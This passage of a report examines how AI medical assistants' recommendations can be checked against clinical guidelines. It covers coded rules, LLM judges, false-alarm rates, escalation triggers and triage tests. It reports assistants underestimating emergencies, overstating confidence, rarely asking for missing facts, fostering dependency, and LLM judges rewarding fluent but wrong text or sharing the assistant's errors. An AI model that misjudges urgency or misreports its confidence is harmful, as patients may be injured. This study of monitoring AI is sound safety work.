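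Each rule also needs a version, because guidelines change. The trial that established dexamethasone's benefit announced its results in June 2020. A program that applied the later rule to the whole period would wrongly count a doctor who withheld the drug in April as deviating from it. An audit of an AI system's past recommendations has to check each one against the version in force that day.

Lichtner and colleagues designed the system to collect updated rules automatically from a central server, because updating them by hand is slow and introduces errors. They still recommend that staff at each hospital review an update before it takes effect, to guard against an attacker tampering with the server and to keep the rules in line with the hospital's own policies.

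### Translating by hand and with language models

Members of the same group later translated a whole set of standards, ten German quality indicators, in *Computer-Interpretable Quality Indicators for Intensive Care Medicine* (von Dincklage, Bublitz and colleagues, 2025). The indicators contained 31 separate measures. The researchers coded all 22 that concerned treatment or its results and left out nine about matters such as staffing and written procedures. Of the 58 medical concepts involved, 52 already had a code in an international vocabulary.

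Their method of catching mistakes would work for any checker. A data specialist who had not seen the original text translated the finished code back into plain sentences. Nine clinicians from six university hospitals, including the original authors, then compared these sentences with what the indicators were supposed to mean, and the team corrected the code until the two matched. This works because a clinician who cannot read code can still see that a sentence has left out a condition.

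Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* that encoding a guideline by hand takes months, on top of the 18 to 24 months it usually takes to write one. They reviewed 47 studies of automating parts of this work, and none showed a validated system that covered every stage from finding the evidence to producing working rules.

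LLMs can now write much of the code for these rules. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a typical sequence. A model extracts each recommendation's population, condition, action, exceptions and evidence grade, and discards recommendations that cannot be written as condition-and-action rules. It turns the rest into decision trees. Once a model has checked the trees for gaps and unclear conditions, they are converted into short programs.

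Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, to convert NICE guidance on pancreatic and lung cancer into 96 logical rules, then asked three clinicians to compare each rule with the original. Most of the rules were correct, and the model rarely invented content. The most common fault was an omission, such as dropping the word "urgent" from a referral. The model also failed to separate the steps in a recommendation to do a scan before draining the bile duct.

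The team then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. Of the recommendations the rules produced, 89% matched those from a version that clinicians had validated. But the rules produced only 77% of the recommendations they should have (the F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 82.5%). Most errors occurred when the LLM extracted facts about the patient. The 20 cases tested only about 64% of the rules. A newer model might do better, but omissions matter a great deal in a checker, because a rule that leaves out "urgent" would pass a recommendation to refer the patient next month.

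Once the rules exist, someone also has to decide how much of the work to leave to the LLM. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same guidelines. In the first, an LLM read the patient's record and ordinary code applied the rules. In the second, the LLM did both. Newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had drafted the rules, which the researchers then tested and corrected. On one benchmark, the method that used code reached the right conclusion in 96% of cases, compared with 84% for the best LLM-only method. On a second benchmark, the two were almost level. The models reading the records were small, with about eight billion parameters, so the gap may well be narrower for the strongest models.

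Correct rules can still give wrong results if the LLM misreads the record. In the same study, code that staged lung cancers from facts the LLM had extracted got the full stage exactly right in at most 32% of cases. The metformin rule is easier because an eGFR is a number in a database, but one cell of its table depends on whether the free-text notes show that a doctor has weighed benefits and risks. *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* (Eapen, Adaramewa and Li, 2026) modifies a CQL engine so that an LLM answers such questions. Accuracy was 72% with one model and 93% with another. The LLM can answer only yes or no, so another part of the system would have to produce the "cannot judge" result.

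### How good a yardstick is a guideline?

A correctly coded rule is only as reliable as the guideline it comes from, and guidelines disagree even about metformin. For a new patient with an eGFR of 38, the American label advises against starting the drug. *Chronic Kidney Disease in Diabetes* (2021) summarises the guideline from KDIGO, an international body for kidney disease, which includes metformin in first-line treatment down to an eGFR of 30. An assistant that recommends metformin for this patient would therefore follow the KDIGO guideline but deviate from the American label.

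The limit of 30 isn't universal either. The *Caring for Australians and New Zealanders with kidney Impairment guidelines commentary* recommends adjusting the dose below 30 and stopping the drug only below 15, so the man with an eGFR of 24 might be able to take a reduced dose. A clinic therefore has to choose one source for each rule, usually a national one. The alerts in Kenyan clinics, for example, use Kenyan guidelines.

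Guidelines also go out of date. Until 2016 the American metformin label used blood creatinine as its measure of kidney function, which is less reliable than eGFR. The FDA changed this after reviewing studies showing that people with mildly reduced kidney function, and some with moderately reduced function, could take the drug safely. A checker still using the old rule would flag good prescriptions. NICE's *Update information* (2026) lists new or revised recommendations on metformin and five other drugs or drug classes for type 2 diabetes. KDIGO has published a draft revision of its diabetes guideline, including the chapter on drugs.

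Many patients do not resemble the people in the trials. *Metformin Use and Clinical Outcomes in Very Elderly Patients* notes that drug trials include few very old people, who often have several diseases and take many medicines. The Austrian guideline recommends metformin as the first drug even for overweight older patients, but adds that it reduces appetite, which can harm someone at risk of malnutrition. A physician who withholds it from a thin 85-year-old has a good reason to deviate from the usual advice. NICE's *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2015, last updated February 2026) states that "It is not mandatory to apply the recommendations" and tells professionals to consider each patient's needs and preferences.

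Software is poor at recognising when a deviation from a guideline is justified. *Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement* (Hoang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of computable guidelines, 14 of which measured adherence. Some gave more weight to serious deviations than to minor ones. But few took account of the patient's other diseases or the clinician's reasons, so whether a deviation was warranted remained "largely unresolved". The clinician's reasons are often missing from the record. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), specialists judged whether each conflict with a guideline was justified.

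These problems support a broader argument that adherence is a poor proxy for good care, partly because most recommendations are weaker than they look. *Impact of the Japanese clinical practice guidelines for management of sepsis* measured adherence to 26 recommendations in a national hospital database, and only two of them were strong. Hospitals followed one of these, to take blood cultures, in about 81% of cases. They followed the other, to admit patients with septic shock to intensive care, in about 40%. Some of the patients who weren't admitted may have received bad care, but others may have been too frail to benefit, or there may have been no free bed. Adherence was at least 70% for all ten recommendations against a treatment, but this may only mean that few doctors would have considered some of those treatments anyway.

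Adherence also depends on a correct diagnosis. If the assistant mistakes type 1 diabetes for type 2, it might recommend metformin alone to a young woman who needs insulin. The recommendation would pass the kidney rule because her kidneys are healthy, and a guideline for type 2 diabetes might support it, but going without insulin could kill her.

Defenders of guideline checks can accept all of this and still argue for checking only absolute contraindications and strong recommendations, where justified deviations are rare and a mistake can do serious harm. Such checks don't have to measure the quality of care as a whole. A flag only sends the case to a physician for review. If the man with an eGFR of 24 turns out to be a reasonable exception, the physician loses a few minutes, whereas a missed contraindication could kill the patient.

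This reply is convincing for rules like the one for metformin, even though Australian practice differs, because a clinic can choose its limit openly and physicians can override it. It does not justify measuring an AI system's safety by its overall rate of agreement with guidelines. A recommendation that raises no flag has broken none of the clinic's written rules, but it may still be wrong.

A narrow set of rules also misses a lot. The share of serious errors that a rule-based checker catches is the share that its rules cover multiplied by the share of those that it detects. Suppose rules about contraindications and strong recommendations cover 40 of the 100 serious errors that the hypothetical service makes each month, and the checker detects 95% of those:

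0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38

It would catch 38 errors, well short of the 80 assumed in the first section. Better code could raise this to 40 at most. To catch more, the clinic would have to write more rules, including weaker ones that produce more false flags, or add a checker, such as a second LLM, that can judge cases no rule covers.

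## Checking each recommendation as it is made

To judge cases that no rule covers, a checker has to read guideline text and doctors' notes, which in practice means adding a machine learning model. Researchers have tested several kinds of model, mostly on stored cases. Some results look good enough for clinical use, but they tend to come from tests in which errors are far more common than they would be in a clinic.

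### What happens inside the checker

A checker needs the recommendation, the patient's record and a library of guidelines that shows when each version applied. It could also receive the assistant's explanation of its advice, but this is risky. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies in which an LLM (the "judge") graded another system's output. One fault it describes is that judges give credit for fluent, confident writing even when the facts are wrong. Withholding the explanation from the checker avoids part of this problem.

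*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested a checker with typical stages on European heart guidelines. An LLM first splits the assistant's answer into single claims. For the man whose eGFR is 24, the assistant might recommend starting metformin, continuing a blood pressure drug and repeating a blood sugar test in three months. A checker that graded all three together could pass the answer despite the metformin error, because the other two recommendations are sound.

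Masimov and colleagues' checker examined only claims about medicine in general. In a clinic, it would also have to compare statements about the patient with the patient's record, because advice that wrongly assumes healthy kidneys can still be consistent with the guideline. Li and colleagues cite a project that did this for summaries of hospital stays. An LLM judge assessed 13,290 statements against patients' records, and its verdicts matched those of experts 89% of the time.

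Next, the software looks for relevant guideline text. It converts every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the claim, and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest (five of them in this study). The size of the passages could matter, because if the software stores a table of 20 recommendations as one passage, the relevant row has little influence on the search. The researchers therefore compared an index of 525 passages with one of 1,035, in which each recommendation stood alone with its strength and evidence grade. They also tried limiting the search to the right guideline or section. None of these changes made much difference to the accuracy of the flags, and between 45% and 51% of them marked real errors in all four set-ups.

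Finally, an LLM compares the claim with the passages and returns "pass", "flag" or "cannot judge". Here, "cannot judge" also covers a search that finds no relevant passage. A flag should include the guideline passage, its version, and the patient's test result and date, so a physician can quickly confirm or reject it.

### Four designs

| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Main advantage | Main weakness |
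|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Code compares recorded values with limits | Same result every time, and easy to inspect | No verdict where no rule applies |
| LLM judge | An LLM compares the recommendation with guideline text | Covers free text and most of a guideline | Makes its own mistakes, and verdicts vary between runs |
| Agreement among models | Several models do the same task, and disagreement raises a flag | Needs neither a guideline nor access to the product's inner workings | Misses errors that the models share |
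| Confidence estimate | A flag goes up when the model's answer is unstable | Cheap | Many wrong answers are stable |

A clinic can combine coded checks with LLM checks. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system for diabetes risk screening, uses code for four kinds of check and an LLM for a fifth, checking whether guideline text supports a claim. The coded checks caught every planted error and raised no false alarms, but each was tested on only three errors and three clean cases. The LLM check caught 16 of 20 claim-passage pairs that had been altered to be wrong. It raised no false alarms on 20 sound pairs, though with so few pairs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. The developers caution that synthetic cases do not establish how reliable the system would be in practice.

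In the hypothetical service, such a combination would have to do slightly better than that to reach a sensitivity of 90%. The rules catch 38 of the month's 100 serious errors, so the LLM would have to catch 52 of the remaining 62, or 84%. Those 62 are also harder to catch, because nobody could easily write rules for them.

### How well LLM judges match physicians

Li and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Simple agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% in the 13 studies that reported it, with a median of 83%. Ten studies reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance (0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78.

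Simple agreement is a poor measure for a checker. In a service where 99% of recommendations are acceptable, a judge that passed everything would agree with physicians 99% of the time but catch no errors. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero. In a milder example from the review, a judge had 80% agreement but a kappa of only 0.59. Measured agreement also depends on the choice of expert. In another study, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%.

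Few of the 134 studies resemble the checker described here. Only six gave the judge retrieved material such as guidelines or patient records. Of the 54 studies on clinical decision support, eight were about treatment and five about safety and quality. The most common judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed well with human reviewers when validating ordinary medical concepts (a kappa of 0.78) but poorly when researchers had altered the concepts (0.24). This is worrying because a checker has to catch subtle errors.

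Two later studies looked more closely at the judges' mistakes. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about four guidelines and used GPT-4.1-mini to check its claims. They then audited all 606 flags by hand, and a hospital physician confirmed each one they thought marked a real error. Only 284 flags (47%) marked real errors. In 235 cases the checker itself was wrong. Another 50 flags arose because the guideline differed from some other source, and 37 because versions of a guideline didn't match.

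The checker was also inconsistent, catching 36% to 41% of the known errors in a single run but 71% to 80% in three runs combined. The physician, who did not know the checker's verdicts, then reviewed 100 claims it had accepted. From this review, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, so a current model might do better.

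In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) used another small model, GPT-5.4-nano, as a judge to find answers that were too definite for the information available. Three physicians rated a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Measured against their ratings, the judge had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 55%, so it flagged nearly half of the answers the physicians considered safe. A judge from a different company, Claude Sonnet 5, was much less strict.

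### Recognising a guideline and applying it

Some of the errors a checker looks for arise because an LLM fails to apply guidance it can recognise. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and, for each one, had an LLM write a conversation in which a doctor applies it to a patient. In the recognition test, models read the whole conversation and listed the recommendations in it, with the titles of the guidelines. In the adherence test, models read the conversation up to just before the doctor applied the recommendation, then wrote the doctor's reply. GPT-4o judged the results.

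| Model | Recognised the recommendation | Named the guideline | Applied the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 30% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 13% | 50% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71% | 5% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 8% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 8% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72% | 4% | 37% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77% | 4% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 5% | 22% |

The gap was wider for the 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days. GPT-5 recognised 87% of these and applied 61%.

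The adherence figures are probably too low in one respect, because each model had only one reply to give a particular recommendation and wasn't told to follow guidelines. A reply that sensibly asked another question first would count as a failure. GPT-4o also judged the replies imprecisely, in one case giving credit for a general mention of immunotherapy when the guideline recommended a specific drug. Its agreement with human reviewers was 0.70 (kappa), but this excludes the roughly 44% of replies that the reviewers rated as partial matches.

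LLMs recognise guidance more often than they apply it, but these results don't establish that they would be better at checking advice than giving it. The recognition test covered only recommendations that were present in the conversation. It did not test whether LLMs notice when the right recommendation is missing or when the advice contradicts it, which a checker must also do. The low scores for naming guidelines do support giving the judge the text instead of relying on its memory.

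Models make many mistakes even when they are given the guideline text. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 7,458 synthetic cases, each supplied with the full guideline and solvable from it alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision in 75% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65% and GPT-5.4 in 63%. When the models had to collect the facts by asking questions, their scores fell to 45%, 29% and 24%. The models sometimes skipped or reversed steps and still reached the right decision, so a judge that checks only the conclusion would miss faulty reasoning.

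Newer models still have trouble with guidelines. In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67% for adherence on a benchmark of cancer guidelines, and Gemini Flash 3.7 scored 62%. *KlinikeBench* (2026) is stricter, because a model passes a task only if it makes the right diagnosis, chooses every necessary action and asks every essential question. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 29% of its 333 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed 24%. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-5's 63%, because the tests differ. They measure models as advisers, so they show that a checker would have many errors to find, but not how well the same models would find them.

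### Agreement and confidence

In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained the five models in the Stanford brain-bleed monitor on 18,370 public head scans, then ran them alongside an FDA-cleared commercial product on 2,919 scans from Stanford. The product was right 91% of the time when all five models agreed with it, but 65% of the time when at least one disagreed.

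The product made 592 errors, and all five models agreed with it in 138 of them (23%). The paper's totals imply that 117 of these 138 errors were missed bleeds. Most of these bleeds were very faint. A radiologist who saw full agreement in these cases would have been more confident in a wrong result.

The monitor flags a reported bleed when at most two of the five models agree with the product, and a negative result only when all five disagree. The researchers weighed the false alarms (flagged results that were in fact correct) against the gain in accuracy, generously assuming that radiologists correct every flagged error. For reported bleeds, the flags were worthwhile wherever they tried them. For negative results, the flags' value depended on how common bleeds were. When 30% of patients had one, accuracy rose by 3.4% with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. When only 5% did, accuracy rose by 0.4%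 with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Stanford HAI adds that the monitor's performance varied with patients' gender, age and race, and that a hospital needs labelled scans to build a monitor for each new use.

This approach would be harder to use for treatment advice because two models can recommend different drugs and both be right, whereas a scan either shows a bleed or does not. Bhatt and Zitnik similarly note that several valid routes through guidelines can lead to the same decision, so comparing a model's reasoning with a single reference route penalises good alternatives. A checker based on agreement would therefore have to look for conflicts that matter clinically and ignore other differences.

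Having several LLMs vote may also be no better than using the best one alone. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Four groups of three models voted on the answers, and on average a group did no better than its best member. On about 6% of the questions, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer.

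The same study shows why confidence is a weak basis for a checker. The researchers asked a model each question several times and used the stability of its answers as a measure of confidence. Average confidence was 95% for correct answers and 88% for wrong answers that could cause serious harm. These harmful answers made up 12% of the total. About two-thirds of them had a confidence of at least 80%, so a checker that flagged only answers below 80% would miss them.

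### Holding a recommendation back or checking it later

A checker can run before or after a recommendation takes effect. If it runs before, it has to be fast because it delays the recommendation. Coded rules take a fraction of a second. The LLMs that Wind and colleagues tested took 18 seconds per question on average, and 27 seconds when the researchers filled the available input with reference text. A checker that splits advice into claims and makes several LLM calls could take longer.

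The flags cause the greater delay. Suppose the checker in the hypothetical service flags 495 acceptable recommendations a month, and a physician takes half an hour on average to clear each one. Patients would wait almost 250 hours a month in total for treatment that was already right. For most of them a half-hour wait is a nuisance, but it could be dangerous for someone who needs an antibiotic for sepsis.

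A check that runs overnight delays nobody, and it can be more thorough because there is time to run it several times and include newly arrived test results. Computing costs are no obstacle, since Masimov and colleagues' whole project cost $51.82 for 1,920 runs, or less than three cents each. At that rate, running a similar checker three times on each of 10,000 recommendations a month would cost about $800. The drawback is that some patients will be harmed before the check runs. For example, if an overnight check finds 90 serious errors and a tenth of them cause harm within hours, it will be too late for nine patients.

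Whether to hold a recommendation until it has been checked depends on how quickly an error would do harm and how easily a physician could reverse it. Penicillin can kill an allergic patient within the hour, so the allergy check has to happen before the prescription goes out. Metformin for a man with an eGFR of 24 can also be held, because diabetes treatment can usually wait a few hours, though a day's doses would rarely hurt even him. Later checks suit weaker recommendations and omissions, such as a statin that the assistant never suggested. A third option is to show the verdict beside the recommendation without blocking it, as the Stanford monitor does for radiologists.

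The clinic also has to decide what happens when the checker crashes or takes too long. For checks that hold recommendations back, the safe choice is to treat either failure as "cannot judge", because if the software let the recommendation through, an outage would look the same as a day without errors.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose the clinic finds a checker with a sensitivity of 90%, up from the 80% assumed in the first section, and the same specificity of 95%. This checker is better than several of the judges above. It catches 90 of the month's 100 serious errors but also raises 495 false flags, so its PPV is only about 15% (90 ÷ 585). At three minutes per flag, a physician would spend about 29 hours a month reviewing all 585, including about 25 hours on false alarms.

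| Errors in 10,000 recommendations | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 95% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 100 | 100% | 55% | 100 | 4,455 | 2% |
| 500 | 90% | 95% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 95% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The third row uses the sensitivity and specificity of Afrasyab's judge, which checked for a different kind of fault. A checker with those figures would be useless in this service because physicians would have to review nearly half of all recommendations.

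The last row shows how a test can overstate a checker's PPV. Developers often test on a set in which half the cases are wrong, as in *DIASENTINEL*. A checker with a PPV of 95% on such a set would have a PPV of 15% in the clinic. A hospital should therefore ask the vendor for sensitivity and specificity, then calculate the PPV from its own error rate. Specificity can also change in the clinic if the test cases were easier than real ones.

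At a sensitivity of 90%, the clinic would need a specificity of about 99.1% to get as many true flags as false ones. It could also reduce false alarms by sending every flag to a second checker and escalating only when both agree. If both checkers have the accuracy given above and make their mistakes independently, they will jointly flag 81 errors and 25 acceptable recommendations, so about three in four escalations will be correct. However, the clinic will miss nine more errors than with one checker. If both checkers instead review every recommendation and the clinic escalates when either raises a flag, it catches 99 errors but gets 965 false alarms.

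Real checkers do not make their mistakes independently, so the benefit of requiring agreement will be smaller than this. Masimov and colleagues compared their checker with a second judge on 906 verdicts, and the two agreed on 74%, with a kappa of 0.51. A second opinion could therefore change many verdicts, but the comparison doesn't show which judge was right.

### Why checkers fail, and what helps

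The most serious failure occurs when the checker makes the same mistake as the assistant. Li and colleagues warn that a model acting as a judge may miss errors in text from a model of the same family, because both learned from similar data. The usual remedy is to use a judge from another company, but models from different companies also share mistakes. Wind and colleagues tested 34 models from seven families on 200 questions. On 15 of the questions, between 18 and 33 of the models chose an answer that could seriously harm a patient. Coded rules are more independent because they don't depend on what a model learned in training, but they only catch the errors they cover.

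Missing facts are a second cause. Afrasyab removed relevant details from medical questions and told four models to list which evidence was present and which was missing before answering. This instruction cut the share of answers that were too definite from 49% to 25% as scored by the strict judge, and by 13 percentage points as scored by Claude Sonnet 5. But in cases that included all the necessary information, it also cut correct diagnoses from 80% to 50%. The drop was small for GPT-5.5 but 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

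These models were giving advice rather than checking it, but a checker with the same instructions could well return "cannot judge" too often. It is safer to have code test whether the required facts are present, as in the metformin rule, and to use an LLM only for facts in free text. Neither method helps when a record looks complete but is not, as with the Berlin patients who had received steroids at another hospital.

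A checker can also retrieve the wrong version of a guideline. Old and new versions often share most of their wording, so a search by meaning can't reliably tell them apart. The clinic should store each version's dates and exclude superseded text before searching. An LLM may still have learned the old version in training, which is another reason to make it cite the passage behind each verdict.

Wind and colleagues' results suggest that good retrieval could prevent many errors. Dangerous errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6% when the models received a short passage that a clinician had written for each question, but only to 9.6% when software retrieved the passages from a radiology website. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote their passages, so no real system could match the 2.6% rate. Adding one distracting sentence to the clinicians' passages raised dangerous errors to 3.5%.

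A checker that has found the relevant text could also correct the recommendation automatically, although this can introduce new errors. Masimov and colleagues' system rewrote the claims it flagged. Only 1.7% of claims in the final answers were wrong, but the rewriting had introduced 35% of those errors. In a clinic, a physician should therefore approve any change to the patient's treatment.

### Trial runs with hidden flags

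Most of this evidence comes from archived or invented cases. Before relying on a checker, a clinic can run it on real recommendations in what Li and colleagues call "silent mode", in which reviewers examine the flags but clinicians do not see them. The clinic can then measure the PPV under local conditions and find practical problems such as slow responses and missing data. Li and colleagues recommend silent mode as a step between tests on old cases and clinical use, but few LLM judges have been tested this way. The Kenyan clinics are a partial exception, since experts there reviewed 1,000 red alerts from live use.

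The reviewers need a plan for dangerous errors. If they find that a patient has just received a contraindicated drug, they have to tell the treating physician, even though this interferes with the trial. Someone should therefore read the most serious flags on the day they appear.

Missed errors are harder to measure than false alarms. In the hypothetical service, the checker misses 10 errors a month among the 9,415 recommendations it passes, so a random sample of 500 passed recommendations would probably contain none. Afrasyab had a similar problem because its first two sets of answers contained too few that physicians considered unsafe. It added a third set of 72 answers, chosen from conditions where unsafe answers were more likely and without reference to the judge's verdicts. A clinic could do the same with high-risk patients, or plant known errors among real cases, although planted errors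 may be easier to spot than natural ones.

The results of a trial run apply only to the version of the checker that the clinic tested. Li and colleagues found that small changes to a judge's instructions can make it stricter or more lenient, and Afrasyab's two judges gave very different counts for the same answers. A clinic that changes its judge could see flags fall sharply even if the assistant makes as many errors as before. It should run the old and new judges side by side for a while before switching.

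## Deciding which cases go to a physician, and how quickly

A flag doesn't help the patient until a clinician acts on it. The clinic has to decide which cases a physician should review and how long each patient can safely wait.

### What triggers an escalation

A serious deviation from a guideline is only one reason to involve a physician.

| Trigger | Example | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Serious deviation | Metformin for a man with an eGFR of 24 | Software holds the prescription |
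| Low confidence | An image reader gives a 55% chance of a tumour | Radiologist reads the scan |
| Missing data | No kidney test on file | Staff order the test |
| Case outside the system's scope | A pregnant woman consults an assistant that nobody has tested in pregnancy | Assistant stops advising and hands over |
| Red-flag symptom | Sudden chest pain | Assistant tells the patient to call an ambulance |
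| Patient's request | A patient asks for a doctor | Assistant hands over |

Low confidence works well as a trigger for escalation in some models that read medical images. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, withholding the least certain 1.8% of predictions removed 35% of the errors, and about two in three of the withheld predictions were wrong. This result comes from a single cut-off on one public image collection, so it may not hold elsewhere. Escalation required much more expert review in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*. On images of the digestive tract at an unfamiliar resolution, accuracy rose from 68% to 85% when experts took the least certain 75% of cases, but the model's sensitivity on the remaining quarter was only 61%.

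An LLM's own statement of confidence is even less useful. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots to judge how urgently psychiatric patients needed care and to state their confidence. The chatbots stated high confidence in 96% of answers, including all 23 that underestimated an emergency.

When information is missing, the system should often ask the patient for it before involving a physician, but LLMs tend not to ask. For *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) built 500 cases in which a patient reveals information in up to three steps, and tested 11 models on part of the set. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Most often they recommended a non-urgent appointment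 instead, and a patient who has already received that advice may never mention the detail that would have changed it. Coded checks like the one in the metformin rule can detect missing data, and a physician should take over when the patient can't provide it.

Whether a case is within the AI's scope needs checking during the conversation as well as before it. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text, at a Boston clinic. They excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Two of the 114 patients who started a session still turned out to have an excluded problem, because their records listed a different reason for the visit from the one they wanted to discuss.

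When a patient has red-flag symptoms, sending them to emergency care takes priority over gathering more information. The scoring rules of *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for patient-facing health agents, normally penalise an agent for giving advice without asking questions, but they make an exception for symptoms such as chest pain or signs of a stroke. In those cases, the agent should refer the patient without extensive questioning.

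A patient's request should also be enough by itself to send a case to a physician, because patients know things about their condition that the record lacks. Martha's Rule in English hospitals similarly lets patients and families ask for an urgent review by a different team if they think staff are missing a deterioration.

Some harms will not set off any of these triggers. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, describe chatbots that foster dependency or reinforce distorted beliefs over weeks of mental health conversations, even though no single message is dangerous. To find these cases, someone has to review how a patient's conversations change over time.

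### Do health assistants send emergencies to care?

When patients use an assistant without a clinician, the red-flag trigger depends on the software recognising an emergency. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, an assistant for the public, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* how it handled 60 case descriptions written by clinicians. They ran each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. Four cases were clear emergencies, and in 33 of the 64 responses to them (52%), the assistant advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

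The four cases covered only two conditions, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in people who lack insulin) and an asthma attack. The asthma attack, in a man who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In one response the assistant identified the rising carbon dioxide in his blood as an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. It made no such errors in 128 responses to a separate set of textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis. The 52% therefore mostly reflects difficulty with conditions that become dangerous as they progress.

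The researchers also found that a banner with a suicide helpline appeared unpredictably. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when the description also included normal blood test results.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied in Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* by giving six other models the 60 cases without the 16 variations. With the original prompt, which required a single-letter answer and forbade questions, the models underestimated the four emergencies in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might describe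 them, the rate was 21% with required single-letter answers and 50% with free-text answers.

The most natural format therefore gave the worst score, partly because of how the test was designed. Every free-text failure was advice to get care the same day, which the four-point scale could only count as "within 24 to 48 hours". Same-day advice is a smaller error than a two-day wait, although it could still be too late for the man with asthma. Many free-text answers also told patients to go to an emergency department if they had a particular sign, but a test with one message can't measure what would happen after the patient checked for it.

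Other tests in 2026 covered more kinds of emergency. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave six assistants 50 cases in Chinese, three times each. The assistants recognised 93% to 100% of emergencies, but two urologists rated 3.1% of all responses as dangerous. Answers also varied between runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 failed to recommend emergency care in at least one of its three runs for three of the 25 emergency cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers questions about breathing problems, three assistants underestimated 8% to 22% of high-risk cases.

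| Test | Systems | Urgent cases underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 52% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six other models, same emergencies | 17%, 21% or 50%, depending on format |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases | 5.5% |
| Cai and colleagues | Six assistants, urological cases | 0% to 7% |
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* | Three assistants, respiratory cases | 8% to 22% |
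| Hua and colleagues | 11 models with a short instruction | 10% to 57% |

These rates aren't comparable, because the tests defined urgency differently and some used much harder cases. All the tests used written cases rather than patients, and companies have since replaced several of the models.

An assistant can also miss few emergencies by sending almost everyone to hospital. As Cai and colleagues point out, an assistant that always recommended the emergency department would have missed none of the emergencies in their study but sent 25 other cases there needlessly. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' test, 97% of the wrong recommendations were too urgent. Hua and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 missed only 10% of urgent cases but recommended professional care in 57% of the cases that did not need it, or did not need it yet. Gemini Pro did this in only 15% of such cases but missed 37% of the urgent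 ones.

A clinic that offers an assistant to patients can write coded rules for the most dangerous symptoms, so that emergency advice does not depend on the LLM. A rule about repeated use of a rescue inhaler without relief would have covered the asthma case. For emergencies that no rule describes, the clinic could run the model several times and act on the most urgent answer, though this would lead to more needless referrals.

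### When a review is worth its cost

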